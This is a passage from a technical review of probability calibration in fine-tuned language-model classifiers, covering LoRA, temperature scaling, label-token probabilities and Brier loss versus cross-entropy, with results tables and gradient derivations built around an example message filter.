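| Joint learning, Wikipedia | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 5.2 |

Joint learning with the task's own text had a lower ECE than full fine-tuning on all six test sets, while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. LoRA reduced the ECE on five test sets but raised it from 1.4% to 5.1% on SWAG, and its accuracy on the three original test sets was 2 to 4 points lower than with full fine-tuning.

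Two things weaken the case for forgetting as the cause. He et al. tuned the settings of the preserving methods but used a software library's defaults for full fine-tuning, so some of the advantage may come from tuning. Growth of the logits would also explain why confidence rises with every training step, and joint learning may work partly by restraining that growth, as any other penalty would. The results on tweets fit the forgetting account better, since the Wikipedia version reduced the ECE from 10.1% to 1.3% on text that the model had not seen in fine-tuning.

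### LoRA variants and the amount of data

*HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on RoBERTa, using tasks from the GLUE benchmark with very different amounts of training data. The figures are averages and standard deviations over several runs.

| Task | Training examples | ECE, full fine-tuning | ECE, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 2,500 | 10.4 ± 4.5% | 12.4 ± 0.7% |
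| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 3,700 | 11.1 ± 2.3% | 8.8 ± 1.2% |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 8,500 | 13.6 ± 0.8% | 12.0 ± 2.5% |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 67,000 | 3.5 ± 1.7% | 4.6 ± 0.1% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 105,000 | 7.2 ± 0.2% | 3.6 ± 1.1% |

Only the difference on QNLI clearly exceeds the variation between runs. Trojan and Gebala conclude that LoRA's effect on calibration depends on the task. The ECE is higher on the three small tasks than on the two large ones, as the theory of overfitting predicts, though the tasks also differ in difficulty.

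The paper's own method uses a small extra network to generate the LoRA matrices for every layer, which made little difference to calibration by itself. One variant fixes one matrix in each LoRA pair at random values and generates only the other. When the extra network was a small transformer, this variant had an ECE of 2.8% on SST-2, compared with 4.6% for ordinary LoRA, while accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.6%. On CoLA, the ECE fell from 12.0% to 10.0%, but the task score, a correlation between predictions and labels, also fell, from 63.9 to 60.7. With a simpler extra network, the same restriction reduced the CoLA score to 48.3 without improving the ECE.

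Longer training made calibration worse in all of their configurations, even while task scores were still improving. Guo et al. and Mukhoti et al. had seen the same pattern in image networks.

More training data doesn't reliably improve calibration. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports the ECE of a fine-tuned text classifier trained on different shares of one dataset. The ECE was 9.6% with a tenth of the data and 4.1% with a fifth. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with a twentieth of the data and by 6.6 points with all of it. The differences between training sizes were about as large as the differences between repeated runs. The training procedure refits temperatures on a held-out part of the data, which had only 14 items in the smallest setting.

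### Class probabilities from label tokens

When every label is a single token, the restricted softmax from the first section is enough to turn label tokens into class probabilities. Labels such as "Science and Technology" need a longer formula. Estienne and colleagues multiply the probabilities of a label's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, and then divide by the total over all K classes:

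$$P(a_k \mid x) = \prod_{m=1}^{M_k} P\bigl(a_k(m) \mid x, a_k(1), \ldots, a_k(m-1)\bigr), \qquad p_k = \frac{P(a_k \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(a_j \mid x)}$$

Here $a_k$ is the name of class k, and $M_k$ is the number of tokens in that name. The developer appends each class name to the prompt in turn and reads off the probabilities instead of having the model write an answer, so the prediction is always one of the classes.

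Another formula, used in *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026), averages the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, so that long labels don't score lower merely because they have more tokens. For example, suppose "Sports" is one token with a probability of 0.30, and "Science and Technology" is three tokens with probabilities of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.95. The product for the longer label is 0.361, which gives it a class probability of 0.55 if these are the only two classes. Averaging the logarithms gives 0.712 instead, which raises the class probability to 0.70. If all labels have three tokens, averaging has the same effect as temperature scaling with T = 3.

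### Worse than ignoring the text

Estienne and colleagues tested label-token probabilities in two models trained to follow instructions, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. They used five datasets: film reviews (SST-2), news articles (AG News), encyclopedia entries (DBPedia), posts from online discussion groups (20 Newsgroups) and customers' questions to a bank (Banking77). Each test set had between 400 and 1,000 texts.

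Raw cross-entropy is hard to compare between a task with two classes and one with 77, so they divided it by the cross-entropy of a classifier that ignores the text and always outputs the class frequencies $f_k$:

$$\text{NCE} = \frac{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)}{-\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k \log f_k}$$

A normalised cross-entropy (NCE) of 1.0 means that the probabilities are no better than knowing the class frequencies, and a value above 1.0 means that they are worse. They normalised the error rate in a similar way, dividing it by the error rate of always choosing the most common class. These are the results before any fine-tuning:

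| Dataset | Classes | Llama: NCE | Llama: error | Qwen: NCE | Qwen: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| AG News | 4 | 1.49 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| DBPedia | 14 | 2.01 | 0.58 | 2.22 | 0.39 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 1.09 | 0.61 | 1.82 | 0.80 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 2.24 | 0.88 | 3.62 | 0.86 |

All the errors are below 1.0, so both models got useful information from the texts. Yet in seven of the ten cases, a user would have had better probabilities by ignoring the model. On AG News, whose four classes are almost equally common, constant probabilities of 0.25 have a cross-entropy of 1.39. Llama's was 1.49 times as high, about 2.07, the same as if it had given the right class a probability of 0.13 every time. Llama's answers were right about 55% of the time, so the high cross-entropy came from the very low probabilities it gave the right class on the other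 texts.

The larger model, Qwen, had much better probabilities on the two tasks with few classes but worse ones on the other three.

### Wrong priors and wrong scale

To find out what was wrong, Estienne and colleagues fitted simple corrections to the probabilities, using a small labelled set. The most useful one has a scale α, which is the same for all classes, and a bias $\beta_k$ for each class:

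$$\tilde{\mathbf{p}} = \text{softmax}(\alpha \log \mathbf{p} + \boldsymbol{\beta})$$

This is temperature scaling with T = 1/α when every bias is zero. The scale α corrects probabilities that are too extreme or too close to uniform overall. The biases correct a mismatch between the model's prior class probabilities and the mix of classes in the task. For example, a language model may give "Business" a higher probability than "Science and Technology" after a certain prompt, whatever the article is about.

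A temperature can't fix this, as an example with the message filter shows. Suppose the correct logit differences between "safe" and "unsafe" for three messages are −1, 0 and 3, which correspond to probabilities of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.95 for "safe". If the model's preference for the word "safe" adds 2 to each difference, they become 1, 2 and 5, and the probabilities become 0.73, 0.88 and 0.99. Subtracting 2 from each difference corrects all three probabilities. Dividing the differences by a temperature can move 0.73 closer to 0.5 but never below it, so the filter would still classify the first message as safe.

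Before fine-tuning, correcting the model's outputs with a temperature alone worked much worse than using a scale and biases, and biases alone came in between. With 512 labelled news articles, the scale and biases reduced Llama's normalised cross-entropy on AG News from 1.49 to 0.55. With 2,464 questions, they reduced it on Banking77 from 2.24 to 0.48. They also reduced the normalised error on Banking77 from 0.88 to 0.51, because changing the biases can change which class gets the highest probability. On SST-2, the correction only reduced Llama's cross-entropy from 0.80 to 0.78, because the model didn't separate positive reviews from negative ones very well with this prompt.

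### What fine-tuning repairs and what it breaks

Estienne and colleagues then fine-tuned both models with LoRA until the training loss stopped improving. They used five training-set sizes for each dataset, each double the last, and repeated every run with five or nine random samples of the data. The table gives the median results for Llama with the smallest and largest training sets. The last column shows the effect of adding a single temperature, which leaves the error unchanged.

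| Dataset | Training examples | Error | NCE, fine-tuned | NCE, with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 32 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| SST-2 | 512 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| AG News | 32 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| AG News | 512 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| DBPedia | 56 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| DBPedia | 896 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 80 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1,280 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
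| Banking77 | 154 | 0.46 | 1.05 | 0.50 |
| Banking77 | 2,464 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The first row shows most clearly that accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse. Fine-tuning on 32 reviews cut Llama's errors by two thirds, from 0.54 to 0.18 (an accuracy of about 91%), but its cross-entropy rose from 0.80 to 1.00, so its probabilities scored no better on average than predicting 50% every time.

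After fine-tuning, temperature scaling alone gave the best results, and adding biases did not improve them. Estienne and colleagues infer that fine-tuning had already corrected the priors and that only overconfidence from overfitting remained. The mathematics of cross-entropy supports the inference about priors. Adding a constant to the logit of class k changes the loss at a rate equal to the average predicted probability of that class minus its frequency in the training data. Training that can adjust this constant therefore converges only when the two match. This corrects the priors only for the class mix in the training set, so a filter trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe messages will still have the wrong priors for real traffic.

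An alternative explanation for the temperature's success is that biases need more data. In the smallest Banking77 setting, about 46 held-out questions would have to determine 77 biases. Regularisation, which limits this kind of overfitting, improved the corrections with biases but didn't make them better than the temperature alone. This result favours Estienne and colleagues' explanation.

The experiments also included methods for preventing this overconfidence during training. One was to use part of the data to find the best number of training steps, then retrain on all the data for that many steps. With 512 reviews, this reduced Llama's cross-entropy on SST-2 from 0.68 to 0.43, but the error rose from 0.15 to 0.17. Label smoothing also improved the probabilities, though the best amount differed between datasets. Fine-tuning to the end and then applying a temperature gave a cross-entropy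 of 0.33 without adding errors.

The benefit of early stopping depends on the measure. A normalised Brier score is less sensitive to the fully trained models' most extreme errors, and by that measure these models were about as good as the early-stopped ones.

### Fitting a temperature without giving up training data

When Estienne and colleagues fitted the temperature on the training examples, the correction changed nothing, because the fine-tuned model was already calibrated on them. Setting some examples aside solves this, but a developer with 154 labelled questions can hardly spare 46 of them. Their recipe uses every example for both purposes:

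1. Fine-tune a first model on 70% of the labelled examples until the training loss stops improving.
2. Run this model on the other 30% and fit the temperature to its probabilities there.
3. Fine-tune a second model, starting again from the original, on all of the examples.
4. Use the second model, with the temperature from step 2.

The recipe relies on both models being overconfident to about the same degree. The second model is trained on more data, so it may need a slightly lower temperature than the first. The main drawback is the additional fine-tuning run.

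Estienne and colleagues describe the combination as the best method for every dataset and training size, but their results for Qwen on SST-2 with 32 examples are an exception. There, the combined method had a normalised cross-entropy of 0.53, compared with 0.45 for fine-tuning alone and 0.32 for the untouched model. A likely reason is that the held-out part had only about ten reviews. Qwen was wrong on only 5 or 6% of reviews, so a sample of ten would more often than not contain no mistakes. The loss on such a sample keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, so the fitted temperature makes the model more confident instead of less. With 512 examples, the combined method reached 0.20, compared with 0.40 for fine-tuning alone.

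In all of these results, the test texts were of the same kind as the training texts and used the same prompt. Estienne and colleagues expect the probabilities to get worse if either the kind of text or the prompt changes.

### Extreme overconfidence in Llama 2

Lin and colleagues report much worse calibration for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, fine-tuned with LoRA on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two options fits a blank in a sentence. ARC and OpenBookQA contain science questions, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage. All figures are percentages.

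| Dataset | LoRA: accuracy | LoRA: ECE | ECE with temperature | ECE, Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small training set | 68.0 | 30.8 | 12.8 | 4.9 |
| WinoGrande, medium training set | 73.7 | 24.9 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 64.9 | 26.1 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 85.2 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 77.7 | 9.8 | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| BoolQ | 85.8 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Plain LoRA's ECE of 30.8% at 68% accuracy implies an average confidence of about 99%. That is close to the worst possible result for an overconfident classifier with this accuracy, since confidence can't exceed 100%. Its log loss was 2.75, four times the 0.69 it would get on a two-option question by giving each option a 50% probability. These figures are surprisingly high because all methods reportedly shared the same settings, including label smoothing and choosing the checkpoint by validation log loss, both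 of which should have held confidence down.

Bayesian-LoRA replaces each LoRA matrix with a probability distribution over matrices. To classify a text, it draws several versions of the matrices, four in these experiments, and averages their predictions. If an answer's probabilities under the four versions are 0.99, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.30, the average is 0.71, so disagreement between the versions reduces confidence. Training takes about 1.2 times as long as with ordinary LoRA, and classification with four draws takes 2.8 times as long.

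Bayesian-LoRA had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on four of the six datasets and a higher one on the two ARC sets. Its advantage was larger on unfamiliar material. Lin and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA with exam questions in computer science, engineering, law and health. Plain LoRA had an ECE of 34 to 38% on these subjects. Temperature scaling reduced it to 16 to 23%, and Bayesian-LoRA reduced it to 11 to 20%. In engineering, however, temperature scaling did better, with 16.1% against 20.4%.

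### Why studies disagree about fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues write that pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated and that fine-tuning often makes them overconfident, and *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) gives a similar account. Estienne and colleagues, by contrast, found that the probabilities were terrible before fine-tuning and mostly much better afterwards. The two accounts use different baselines. A pretrained model can predict words well, as RoBERTa did, without giving good probabilities for the labels of a task it has never seen.

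Fine-tuning Qwen with the same method made its probabilities worse on one task and better on another. On SST-2, where its probabilities were already good, fine-tuning on 512 examples raised the normalised cross-entropy from 0.32 to 0.40. On Banking77, fine-tuning on 2,464 examples lowered it from 3.62 to 0.12.

Other comparisons leave out the model as it was before fine-tuning. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports better calibration after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning, which is training on rewards. This doesn't show whether supervised fine-tuning improved or damaged the model's original calibration.

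Newer models seem to be better calibrated after fine-tuning. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters using ordinary LoRA, its ECE was 4.3% on ARC-Challenge and 5.0% on OpenBookQA, compared with 26.1% and 9.8% for Llama 2. Part of the difference may be due to Qwen3's higher accuracy, which can hide overconfidence.

It helps to compare the ECE with the error rate, which is the highest ECE a classifier can have if it is overconfident at every level of confidence. In Desai and Durrett's experiments, RoBERTa was wrong on 8.8% of the SNLI examples and had an ECE of 1.9%, about a fifth of this maximum. In Trojan and Gebala's experiments, fully fine-tuned RoBERTa was wrong on 7.4% of the QNLI examples and had an ECE of 7.2%, so its confidence was close to 100% even when it was wrong. The two error rates are similar, but only the first model's confidence helps much in identifying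 errors.

On WinoGrande, the larger training set made Llama 2 right more often without making it noticeably less certain when it was wrong. Its error rate fell from 32.0 to 26.3%. Its ECE also fell, from 30.8 to 24.9%, but this is little evidence of better calibration, because the ECE was about 95% of the maximum in both cases.

Training length probably explains part of the gap between the two RoBERTa results, since Trojan and Gebala found that calibration worsened with longer training. It also affects the comparison with Estienne and colleagues, who deliberately trained until the training loss stopped falling. Their figures for plain fine-tuning therefore describe a model that may well have overfit, while He and colleagues stopped after three passes through much larger datasets.

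The test data can affect calibration more than all of these factors. With the same weights, BERT's ECE was five times as high on HellaSWAG as on SWAG. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* recommends checking calibration on held-out examples from the setting where the classifier will be used, because the size of the training set alone doesn't determine how well calibrated it will be. For a message filter, that means labelling a sample of real traffic, and labelling a new sample when the traffic changes.

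## The Brier score as a training loss

A developer can replace the loss that produces overconfident probabilities instead of correcting the probabilities after training. Training with Brier loss minimises the Brier score of the softmax probabilities instead of cross-entropy. The idea goes back to the early days of backpropagation, the standard method for computing how each weight affects the loss. *Well-classified Examples are Underestimated in Classification with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used the squared distance between probabilities and labels as the loss when they introduced backpropagation for neural networks in 1986.

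### One training step

Suppose a message filter is learning from a message with the label "unsafe". From the text, the model computes two logits, 2.0 for "safe" and 0.5 for "unsafe". Their difference is z = 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5, and the softmax gives "unsafe" a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} = 0.182.$$

With y = 1 for "unsafe", the squared error is (0.182 − 1)², or 0.67. The cross-entropy would be 1.70.

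Training then needs the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with z. The squared error changes with p at the rate 2(p − y), and p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p), so

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}(p-y)^2 = 2(p-y)\,p(1-p).$$

Cross-entropy changes with p at the rate (p − y)/(p(1 − p)). The denominator cancels the factor from the softmax, which leaves

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\bigl[-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)\bigr] = p-y.$$

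For this message, the gradient is −0.82 under cross-entropy and −0.24 under Brier loss. Both gradients are negative, so gradient descent raises z, the logit of "unsafe", under either loss. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the effect of each weight on z, which is the same for both losses. Plain gradient descent therefore changes every weight 0.30 times as much under Brier loss as under cross-entropy.

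With K classes, a change in one logit changes every probability:

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_k} = p_j(\mathbb{1}[j=k]-p_k).$$

Adding up the effects on all K squared errors gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_k}\sum_j (p_j-y_j)^2 = 2p_k\Bigl[(p_k-y_k)-\sum_j p_j(p_j-y_j)\Bigr],$$

compared with $p_k - y_k$ for cross-entropy. The factor $p_k$ in front means that a class with a probability near zero gets almost no gradient, even if it is the right class.

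With two classes, this gradient is twice the binary one, because the summed score is twice the binary score. Some papers halve the sum, so a learning rate from one paper may not suit another's version of the loss.

### Easy examples and confident mistakes

The table shows the size of the binary gradient for three predictions.

| Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
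| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0196 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

The Brier gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by 2p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the true class. This factor is at most 0.5 and approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The Brier gradient is largest in magnitude, at about 0.30, when p is one third.

When the true class has a probability of 0.99, cross-entropy has a gradient 50 times as large as Brier loss. Training repeatedly on examples the model already gets right inflates its logits and makes it overconfident, and Brier loss stops this sooner. However, *Well-classified Examples are Underestimated in Classification with Deep Neural Networks* argues that even the cross-entropy gradient fades too early on correct predictions, which weakens the features the network learns. If that is right, Brier loss makes the problem worse because its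 gradient fades even earlier.

Brier loss also has a gradient about 50 times smaller than cross-entropy's when the true class has a probability of only 0.01. This helps when the label is wrong, such as when a moderator has marked a harmless message as unsafe, because training does little to make the filter memorise the mistake. But if the label is right and the message is just hard to classify, perhaps because its author disguised a harmful request, the filter learns almost nothing from it. The gradient can be equally small in both cases because the loss depends only on the probabilities and the label, which can be the same.

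In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested this trade-off with a related loss, 1 − p for each token of a written answer, where p is the probability the model gives the right token. Its gradient is p(1 − p), or 0.0099 when p is 0.01. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already gave the training tokens an average probability of 0.81. Training on 1 − p raised its average score on five tests to 36.5%, compared with 22.7% after training on cross-entropy. On puzzles about letters drawn with text characters, where the average probability was about 0.01, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% after training on cross-entropy and none after training on 1 − p.

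These results concern what the models learned, not their calibration. The loss 1 − p is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which is not a proper score. But Brier loss has a similarly small gradient at low probabilities, so it could fail in the same way on a task that is completely new to the starting model.

### How fast the logits grow

The simplest model of separable data has a single logit z, which starts at zero, and training examples that are all correct whenever z is positive. Let t be the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. Under cross-entropy, z grows like log t, as the margins did in Soudry and colleagues' analysis. Under Brier loss, it grows at the rate 2p(1 − p)², or about $2e^{-2z}$ once z is large. Then $e^{2z}$ grows at a rate of about 4, so

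$$z \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log(4t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log t + 0.69.$$

Ten times as much training adds 1.15 to the logit, half as much as under cross-entropy. The exact solutions give these values:

| t | Logit, cross-entropy | Confidence | Logit, Brier loss | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.898 | 1.34 | 0.793 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.990 | 2.83 | 0.944 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.9990 | 4.10 | 0.984 |
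| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.9999 | 5.28 | 0.995 |

Suppose this is a filter with 95% accuracy on new messages. Its confidence passes 0.95 at t = 21 under cross-entropy and at t = 122 under Brier loss. Brier loss therefore leaves more time to stop training before the filter becomes overconfident. But the squared error on the training set still falls whenever z grows, so the filter still becomes overconfident if training continues long enough.

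In the same model, Brier loss corrects a confident mistake more slowly than cross-entropy does. Raising the true class's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about ten times as long, and raising it from 0.0001 to 0.5 takes about 490 times as long.

These comparisons all assume plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. If all the gradients shrink together, the steps hardly shrink, so much of the difference in speed would disappear in the one-logit model. Brier loss would still change the relative influence of easy, uncertain and hard examples within a batch.

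### The same ideal minimiser

Both losses are strictly proper, so their expected values are lowest at the true probabilities. Consider again the filter with 95% accuracy and the same confidence p in every answer. On new messages, the average gradient with respect to its logit difference is

$$p-0.95 \quad \text{(cross-entropy)}, \qquad 2p(1-p)(p-0.95) \quad \text{(Brier loss)}.$$

Both gradients are zero at p = 0.95, and they lower the confidence when it is higher. The two losses would produce the same classifier given unlimited data, a model flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, and training that reaches the minimum. If Brier loss gives better calibration in practice, the cause must be finite data, the limits of the model or the path of optimisation.

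The two gradients differ greatly in size when the filter is very overconfident. At a logit difference of 8, where the confidence is 0.9997, the average gradient is 0.05 under cross-entropy and 0.00003 under Brier loss. Brier loss is therefore better at preventing extreme confidence than at reducing it. If a developer switches to Brier loss after cross-entropy has already produced logit differences this large, the new loss is unlikely to bring them down quickly, even with plenty of new data.

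### Flat regions and local minima

Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logit, meaning that its slope never decreases as the logit grows. Its second derivative is p(1 − p), which is always positive. For an example whose true class has probability p, the second derivative of the binary Brier loss is

$$2p(1-p)^2(3p-1),$$

which is negative when p is below one third. The curve bends the wrong way there and flattens out as p approaches zero, so a model can get stuck.

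For example, suppose a model has one weight w and computes the logit of "unsafe" as wx. It trains on two unsafe messages, one with x = 1 and the other with x = −10. The total Brier loss has a minimum of about 0.32 near w = −0.2. But if training starts at w = 2, the second message has a logit of −20 and almost no gradient. The first message's gradient keeps increasing w, so the total loss settles near 1 and the second message stays misclassified. Under cross-entropy, the second message has a gradient of nearly 10 with respect to w, so training lowers w to the minimum near −0.28.

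A deep network's loss is not convex in its weights under either objective. *Be Careful What You Backpropagate* (Øland, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) argues that extra curvature at the output still matters because backpropagation passes it to every earlier layer.

Golik, Doetsch and Ney (2013), in *Cross-Entropy vs. Squared Error Training*, found the expected difficulty when training networks for speech and handwriting recognition. They used a softmax with both losses, so only the loss differed. Starting from random weights, the speech network got 30.9% of words wrong with cross-entropy and 47.4% with squared error, even after they tuned the learning rate and other settings. For handwriting, the error rate was 22.7% with cross-entropy and 24.4% with squared error, and squared error needed 25 passes through the data instead of 5. Many misclassified training examples had tiny gradients under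 squared error, which Golik and colleagues consider the reason for the poor results.

### Learning speed with many classes

The speech network had 4,500 output classes and the handwriting network had 79, which may help explain why squared error did so much worse on speech. A new classification head initially gives each of K classes a probability of about 1/K. At that point, the gradient for the right class is K/2 times smaller under the summed Brier loss than under cross-entropy. With two classes the gradients are equal, but with the 77 classes of the banking questions the factor is 38.5, and with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens it is about 25,000.

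In September 2026, Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues, in *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, worked out how this affects the whole course of training. In their simplest setting, each class has one input vector at right angles to all the others, and every input has a certain label. Training starts with all weights at zero and follows the gradient of the expected loss. If p is the probability of the right class for inputs from a class with frequency π, then

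$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{K}{K-1}\,\pi\,p(1-p)^2 \quad \text{(cross-entropy)},$$

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \left(\frac{K}{K-1}\right)^2 \pi\,p^2(1-p)^3 \quad \text{(half the summed Brier loss)}.$$

The extra factor of p slows the start of training. The time until the model learns a class is proportional to (log K)/π under cross-entropy and to K/π under Brier loss. According to the exact formulas, reaching a probability of one half takes about 17 times as long under Brier loss as under cross-entropy with 77 classes, and about 4,250 times as long with 50,257. Under both losses, the model learns common classes before rare ones, so the delay is longest for rare classes.

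The extra factor of 1 − p slows the end of training. Once the model has learned every class, the cross-entropy of its predictions falls in proportion to K/t if it trains on cross-entropy. If it trains on Brier loss, the cross-entropy falls only in proportion to $t^{-1/2}$, provided that the class frequencies drop off quickly enough. Tsiolis and colleagues treat this as a disadvantage, which is correct in their setting because the true probability of the right class is always 1. The same slowness delays overconfidence in a classifier that has memorised its training labels but still makes mistakes on new messages.

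The theory describes a linear model that starts with no knowledge. On ImageNet, a set of photographs with 1,000 classes, Tsiolis and colleagues tested the prediction for cross-entropy but not the one for squared error. A pretrained language model that predicts label tokens may already give the right label a substantial probability, which would avoid most of the initial delay.

### Squared loss on logits

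Papers also use "squared loss" for a different objective, which compares the raw outputs with the labels and has no softmax:

$$\sum_k (z_k-y_k)^2, \qquad \text{with gradient } 2(z_k-y_k).$$

This gradient has no factor that vanishes at extreme predictions, so confident mistakes have a large effect. In Tsiolis and colleagues' setting, the time to learn a class is proportional to 1/π, however many classes there are. The outputs also have finite targets, 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, so an output of 1.5 for the right class adds 0.25 to the loss. Brier loss, by contrast, never penalises a logit for being too large in the right direction.

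The outputs of such a model have to be converted to probabilities. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*, code the two classes as 1 and −1, so the ideal output is 2η − 1, where η is the true probability of the first class. An output of 0.4 corresponds to a probability of 0.7, but an output of 1.2 would correspond to 1.1, which is not a probability.

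Applying a softmax afterwards does not solve this. With labels of 1 and 0, a perfect fit has a logit of 1 for the right class and 0 for every other class. The softmax turns these logits into a confidence of 0.73 with two classes and 0.035 with 77, so the classifier would look underconfident even though it is always right.

Hu, Wang and colleagues prove that very wide networks with one hidden layer and a weight penalty recover the true probabilities when trained with squared loss on raw outputs. Hui and Belkin (2021), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained With Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, report that this loss gave better results than cross-entropy in most of their language and speech experiments. Neither result is direct evidence for Brier loss, which is computed on probabilities.

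### Starting from a cross-entropy model

Most of the difficulties at the start of training disappear if the model already gives the right classes reasonable probabilities. Golik and colleagues trained their networks on cross-entropy until more training no longer helped, then switched to squared error. The word error rate fell from 30.9% to 30.5% for speech, after only three more passes through the data, and from 22.7% to 21.9% for handwriting.

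*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in models that write text, applying Brier loss to the whole vocabulary at every token. Models trained from scratch with Brier loss learned more slowly than those trained with cross-entropy and did worse on two translation tasks and a summarisation task. But switching a partly trained English–German model from cross-entropy to Brier loss, with the total number of steps unchanged, raised its BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 27.6 to 28.0. When LLaMA-7B was fine-tuned to follow instructions, using Brier loss instead of cross-entropy raised its average BLEU score over four translation directions by 3.3 points.

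While the English–German model trained on Brier loss, its Brier score improved but its log loss got much worse. Shao and colleagues conclude that improving one loss can worsen the other, even though both have the same optimum. The likely cause is that Brier loss has small gradients at low probabilities, so it does little to stop the probability of an unexpected but correct word from falling towards zero. A developer who selects checkpoints by validation log loss might therefore reject a model whose Brier score is improving.

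### Learning rates, label tokens and mixed losses

A learning rate chosen for cross-entropy may be too low for Brier loss. The best rate for Golik and colleagues' handwriting network was 0.001 with cross-entropy and 0.01 with squared error. For speech, the rates were closer, at 0.008 and 0.01, but the batch size was 2,048 with cross-entropy and 256 with squared error. Shao and colleagues changed no settings for Brier loss and suggest that this may have put it at a disadvantage in training from scratch.

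With a pretrained model and an optimiser like Adam, the same learning rate can work for both Brier loss and cross-entropy. In *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026) used a rate of 0.0003 for both, over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Their models generate text by gradually removing noise from it. The output was more predictable to a separate language model after training on Brier loss, with a perplexity of 34.9 compared with 53.6 for cross-entropy (lower is better). The paper also estimated perplexity on held-out text in two ways, and each loss was better by one of them. On a second dataset with a smaller vocabulary, cross-entropy was better by both. These results show that a large vocabulary does not rule out Brier loss for a pretrained model, but they don't measure a classifier's calibration.

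A developer who reads class probabilities from label tokens can compute the softmax over those tokens alone instead of the whole vocabulary. Suppose "safe" and "unsafe" each start with a probability of 0.01, and other tokens share the remaining 0.98. With a softmax over the whole vocabulary, the gradient on the correct label's logit has a size between 0.02 and 0.04. With a softmax over the two labels, each has a probability of 0.5 and the gradient has a size of 0.5. Training this way doesn't teach the model to write the label, but this doesn't matter for a filter that only reads the two logits.

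Another option is to mix the losses, for instance 10% cross-entropy and 90% binary Brier loss. The mixture is still strictly proper, and its gradient is

$$(p-y)\bigl[0.1+0.9\times 2p(1-p)\bigr].$$

For a true class with a probability of 0.01, this gradient has magnitude 0.117, six times as large as with Brier loss alone, so confident mistakes again have a substantial effect on training. But the cross-entropy term also dominates once confidence in the true class passes about 0.94. From then on, the logit in the one-logit model again grows like log t, only later than with cross-entropy alone. Adding a small share of cross-entropy therefore removes much of Brier loss's protection against overconfidence in long training runs.

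When Shao and colleagues adapted label smoothing to Brier loss, they added a logarithmic penalty only for classes whose probability is below the smoothed target. They did this because Brier loss alone gives a model little reason to match the smoothed targets. With 100 classes and a smoothing factor of 0.1, the target is 0.901 for the right class and 0.001 for each other class. A model that predicts the right class with certainty has an infinite cross-entropy against these targets, but its expected Brier loss is only 0.01 above the minimum. Unlike mixing in ordinary cross-entropy, the added penalty discourages the model from pushing the other classes' probabilities towards zero. On ten small translation tasks, the average BLEU score was 33.9 for the cross-entropy model they started from, 33.8 with smoothed Brier loss, and 34.5 with the extra penalty.

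## Experiments on classifiers trained with squared losses

If the gradient calculations are right, Brier loss should make the logits grow more slowly, and should also slow learning when there are many classes. Experimental results are mostly consistent with this, but most of the experiments used small models, and few researchers rescaled the cross-entropy model's logits with a fitted temperature before comparing it with the Brier-trained model.

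### Brier loss and cross-entropy in 2020

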